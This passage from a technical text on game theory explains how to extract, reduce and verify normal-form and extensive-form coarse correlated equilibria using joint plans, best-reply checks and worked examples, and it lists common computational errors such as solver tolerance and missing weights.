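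For example, the item for R in the give-or-keep game has weight 2/3, and the solver might return 2/3 for "give" and 1/3 each for h and t. Dividing by 2/3 yields probability 1 for "give" and 1/2 each for h and t. Stored strategies can also be mixed, which causes no problem because the two players' draws are independent within an item.

### How many joint plans are enough

Cheval and colleagues use a Carathéodory argument to show that a polynomial number of joint plans can reproduce any NFCCE or EFCCE, including the probability of every leaf. If we only need to preserve the optimal value, even fewer plans can be enough.

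A linear program with one variable for the probability of each joint plan has the incentive inequalities and one equation that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If it has an optimum, it has an optimal corner solution, with at most as many non-zero variables as constraints. The smallest Sheriff game has more than 1.2 million joint plans, but only 286 incentive inequalities for NFCCE and 848 for EFCCE, so 287 joint plans are enough for an optimal NFCCE and 849 for an optimal EFCCE.

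To find such a list, a designer can solve the linear program again using only the plans in the longer list from the subtraction procedure, and ask for a corner solution. The simplex method returns one automatically. Farina and colleagues used a barrier method without the final step that moves to a corner, which tends to leave many small positive probabilities.

In the give-or-keep game, the four plans reduce to three. "R; guess h, give" and "R; guess t, give" have the same payoffs, and replacing one with the other doesn't help anyone who refuses. The mediator can therefore assign their combined probability of 2/3 to one of them. This changes ξ(h, ∅), but that doesn't matter because Player 2 earns nothing after L whatever Player 1 guesses.

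### The best-reply checks

The NFCCE check takes three steps for each player i:

1. For every leaf, add up the probabilities of the joint plans in which all the other players make their moves on the path to it. Multiply the total by the probability of the chance moves.
2. Work up the tree from the bottom, choosing player i's best action at each information set after adding up the values over all its nodes.
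3. Subtract what player i earns by following the mediator. The result is the gain from refusing, which must not be positive.

The first step does not use player i's own recommendations. With three or more players, it must keep the other players' plans in the combinations the mediator drew, because multiplying their separate frequencies would remove the correlation between them.

For EFCCE, we repeat the calculation at every information set I, counting only the joint plans in which player i's own plan leads to I, and only the leaves after I. The result is the gain from refusing at I multiplied by the probability of reaching I while following the recommendations. Dividing by that probability gives the gain to a player who has reached I.

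These are the results for the 28/3 solution:

| Where the player refuses | Chance of getting there | Following | Best refusal | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, before play | 1 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0 |
| Player 1, after L | 1/3 | 4 | 2 | −2/3 |
| Player 1, after R | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Player 2, before play or at the first move | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Neither player gains by refusing before play, so the solution is an NFCCE. It is not an EFCCE because Player 1 gains 1 by refusing at R.

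The table also lets us test the checking program. A player's weighted gains at the information sets where they may move first must add up to their gain before play, because the best refusal before play consists of the best continuation from each of those information sets. The weighted gains here, −2/3 and 2/3, pass this test.

Passing the check proves that the mixture is an equilibrium, but not that it is the best one. Proving optimality also requires the welfare computed from the list to equal an upper bound, such as the one from the dual multipliers.

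### Common errors

The incentive checks alone can miss a relaxed plan that no mixture produces. For the invalid vector in the two-bit game, the solver reports a welfare of 2. A program that draws a₀, then b₀ and b₁ given a₀, and finally a₁ given b₀ gives both players the same bit for every deal. This mixture passes the NFCCE and EFCCE checks, but its welfare is 1.5. With this program, the error shows up only when we compare the two welfare values. The subtraction procedure fails at once, because every joint plan uses at least one entry that is already zero. Fractions alone don't indicate an error, since the valid 28/3 solution has many.

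A solver can accept a bad plan if its tolerance is larger than a player's gain from refusing the plan. In the satisfiability game, Player 1 can stay out for a guaranteed payoff of 1. Suppose the formula has 1,000 clauses, of which at most 999 can be true together. If the mediator tells Player 1 to enter and uses the best assignment, Player 1 earns 0.999 and would gain 0.001 by refusing. With a tolerance of 0.01, the solver accepts this plan and reports a welfare of 1.998, although the true optimum is ε. The check reveals the small positive gain, and solving again with a tighter tolerance makes the reported welfare drop sharply.

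Farina and Sandholm point out that a barrier method's vector may also violate the balance equations slightly, so they report the larger of that violation and the gain from deviating. A list of joint plans is always valid, so only the gains matter. If the list is short, a designer can solve for the probabilities again in exact fractions. As another safeguard, the designer can require accepting to beat refusing by a small margin, where the game allows it. In the give-or-keep game, a margin of 0.01 for Player 1 lowers welfare from 9.333 to 9.307.

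Mistakes with the weights can hide a real gain or create a false one. Suppose the mediator in the give-or-keep game recommends "R, give" with probability 0.01 and "Lh; guess h, keep" otherwise. Welfare is 4.08, above the EFCCE optimum of 4. Player 1's weighted gain at R is 0.01, so a program with that tolerance accepts the plan, although a player who reaches R gains 1. It is therefore best to list both the weighted gain and the gain conditional on reaching that point.

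Leaving out the weights causes false alarms. Suppose a buyer earns 1 from a sound car and loses 5 on a faulty one, and one offered car in a hundred is faulty. Buying is worth 0.94 on average, but a program that adds the two payoffs without weighting them gets −4 and reports a large gain from not buying. In the give-or-keep game, Player 1's unweighted gains at L and R are −2 and 1, which add up to −1 instead of the 0 found before play.

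Using the wrong concept's constraints often produces a welfare that is too high or too low. An "EFCCE" worth 28/3 in the give-or-keep game must come from the NFCCE constraints. When the optimum is unknown, the two mixtures that Zhang and colleagues use to separate the concepts make good test cases. In both, Player 1 signals a chance draw to Player 2 and sometimes guesses the reply. A correct program should find these largest weighted gains for Player 1:

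| Mixture | Refusing before play | Refusing a move before hearing it | Refusing a move after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two codes, with a wrong guess | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| One code, or everyone goes right | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The 1/4 in the middle column comes from the guess. Play reaches it a quarter of the time, and guessing left there earns 2 instead of 1. A program that mistakenly used Player 2's overall frequencies would treat the reply as a coin flip, calculate the value of refusing as 1, and miss the gain.
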